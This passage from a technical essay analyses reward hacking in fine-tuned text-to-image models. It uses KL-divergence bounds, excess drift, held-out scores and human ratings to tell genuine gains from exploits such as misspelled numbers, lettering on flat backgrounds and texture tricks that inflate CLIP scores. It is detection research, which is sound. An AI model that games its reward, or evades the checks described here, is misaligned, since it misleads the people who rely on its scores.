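Raising GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least 0.95·ln(0.95/0.63) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.37), or about 0.29 nats. If a base model drew flowers for the prompt "Four roses" 5% of the time and the tuned model did so 95% of the time, the minimum would be 2.65 nats.

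The overall GenEval score hides large differences between skills. Zhu and colleagues list the category scores for the base model and for the Flow-GRPO model that reached 0.95, and the minimum for each category can be calculated from these scores.

| Category | Base model | Tuned model | Minimum output KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
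| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.36 |

The average of these minimums is 0.40 nats, more than the 0.29 calculated from the overall score, because concentrating the improvement in a few categories requires more KL than spreading it evenly. Calculating the minimum for each prompt would raise the average again. If the base model never produced a passing image for a prompt, no finite KL would be enough.

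Without any training, a user who generates three images with the base model and keeps one that passes has a success rate of 1 − 0.37³, or 0.95. The best-of-n formula from the section on curves gives a KL of 0.43 nats for n = 3, but it assumes that no two images have the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and random choice among equals, the KL is only 0.29 nats, the minimum for that success rate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can greatly overestimate the KL when there are few distinct outcomes. Matching the tuned model's score on position this way would take 17 images per prompt.

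Mroueh's bound gives a similar minimum distance for a reward with many possible values. If the rewards have Gaussian tails, raising the average by two of the base model's standard deviations requires a distance of at least 2 nats. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the same square-root limit applies to improvements in the true reward.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound with an equation for models that make the best possible trade-off between reward and output KL:

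rise in average reward = β·[ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ]

where P is the tuned model, Q is the base model and β is the penalty strength. It follows from the formula for the reward in the section on the KL bound: average both sides over each model's images and subtract. For the rise from 0.63 to 0.95, the two divergences are 0.29 and 0.48 nats, and β is about 0.41, which gives 0.32 as it should.

### Drift beyond the minimum

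The argument about early stopping divided a model's KL into the least that its reward requires and extra drift. For a pass rate, the division is

output KL = minimum + q·KL(passing images) + (1 − q)·KL(failing images)

where the last two divergences compare the tuned and base models within each group. The sum of the last two terms is the excess drift, which is zero if the model changes only how often it passes.

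Excess drift, the KL that the score gain doesn't explain, is more informative than the total. Suppose two models each have an output KL of 1.5 nats. One raised its position score from 0.24 to 0.99, which explains 1.36 nats. The other raised its colour score from 0.81 to 0.92, which explains only 0.05 nats. The second model has changed in many ways that its higher score didn't require.

Excess drift can also expose an exploit that the base model rarely produces, such as the misspelled numbers in the DDPO counting experiment. If the base model draws the right number of turtles in one image out of 20, doing so every time requires 3.0 nats of drift. If it adds misleading words to one image in a million, doing that every time requires at least 13.8 nats. An exploit that is already common among the base model's passing images, such as a plain background, adds little or no excess drift. Some excess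 drift is harmless, such as an unrequested cartoon style, and some may be an improvement that the proxy does not measure.

Trajectory KL also counts differences in the routes to an image, so subtracting the minimum from it does not give the excess drift. For a rise from 0.63 to 0.95, the minimum is about 0.3 nats, but a trajectory KL of 100 nats does not imply 99.7 nats of unnecessary change. The minimum is useful only for identifying reported values that are too low. A reported KL of 0.01 from the original base model after such a rise must be an average over steps or coordinates, or contain an error.

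Nobody can compute the output KL for real images either, but a developer can build a comparison set with no excess drift. The developer generates many base-model images for each prompt, sorts them by whether they pass, and mixes the two groups to match the tuned model's proportions of passes and failures. The distance between this set and the tuned model's images then reflects only the excess drift.

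The same collection gives a baseline for held-out scores. If the base model's passing images average 1.0 on a held-out score and its failures average 0.6, a model with a 95% pass rate and no excess drift would average 0.98. If the tuned model averages 0.5, the higher pass rate can't explain the low score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* covers the general case, in which a model is trained on one reward and its gain is measured with another.

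### Four combinations

A model can be near the base model or far from it, and its images can be better or worse.

| Distance | Outcome | Example | Would distance alone give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Improved | Flow-GRPO on GenEval with a KL penalty | Yes |
| Small, for a measure of layout | Hacked | Patchy textures that raise a CLIP score while the bird stays the same | No, it would miss the problem |
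| Large | Improved | "Four roses" | No, it would give a false alarm |
| Large | Hacked | Lettering on flat backgrounds in Zhu and colleagues' run | Yes |

Only the last example has a published distance, and the others are placed based on researchers' descriptions. The examples show that all four combinations are plausible, but not how common each is. A warning based on distance would work well if most models far from the base were hacked and most nearby ones were not, but nobody has measured this.

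### Evidence that separates the cases

Held-out scores are the most common addition to distance measurements. In Zhu and colleagues' text-rendering comparison, AWM and DiffusionNFT both reached an accuracy of 0.97, but their ImageReward scores fell from the base model's 0.87 to −0.64 and −0.81. Drops this large are hard to explain as anything but damage, and they appeared even though Zhu and colleagues had chosen early checkpoints, where the hacking was less severe.

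Smaller changes are harder to interpret. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) argues that its gains on GenEval are not due to hacking, because CLIPScore also rose. PickScore fell slightly late in training, which the paper attributes to GenEval rewarding simple, unambiguous pictures. The higher CLIPScore is good evidence that the images fit their prompts better, but the drop in PickScore could still be the start of overoptimization, since simplifying a picture to suit a detector is one way to exploit it.

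Held-out scores can also miss a visible fault. With guidance in the text-rendering task, AWM scored 0.96 on ImageReward and above the base model on HPS, but Zhu and colleagues found that its sample images looked over-saturated. A score designed to detect a particular fault can help. Hong and colleagues wrote a prompt for a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and refined it automatically on about 200 examples. The resulting score was higher for the clean image in 80% of their pairs, compared with 68% for the best existing scorer. They don't make clear whether these pairs were separate from the examples used to refine the prompt, so the 80% may be too high.

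Measuring diversity reveals a collapse that single-image scores can't detect, as in Flow-GRPO's training on PickScore. Checking each prompt separately reveals damage that doesn't show in the average. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports that the highest achievable reward differs between prompts. If training pushes every prompt towards the same target, a prompt with a low maximum may be able to approach that target only by exploiting flaws in the reward, even while the average looks good. Checking a single prompt can also show that a large change was intended, as with "four roses".

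Human ratings come closest to measuring what the proxy reward stands for. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used them to compare its own method, which trains a reward adversarially, with tuning on standard rewards. Raters preferred the adversarial method's images in 70% of comparisons on image quality in the PickScore experiment and in 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics in the text-accuracy experiment. The paper concludes that tuning on PickScore tends to lower image quality and that tuning on text accuracy slightly harms aesthetics.

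Raters who see only one image from each model can't tell whether a model has lost variety. Fan and colleagues showed their eight raters sets of four images from each model, made from the same seeds, which gave them some chance of noticing repetition.

No published study appears to have measured how well distance from the base model predicts human judgements of tuned image generators. Fan et al. and Han et al. collected human ratings but did not compare them with these distances. Zhu et al. write that a large, unstable KL usually occurs with severe reward hacking, but they base this on a few training runs and their own judgement of the images.

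Following one model through training isn't enough to test whether distance indicates damage, because both tend to grow with time and would be correlated even if distance added no information beyond the number of training steps. A stronger test would take models trained by several methods to the same proxy reward, have people compare their images with the base model's without knowing which is which, and check whether the more distant models do worse.
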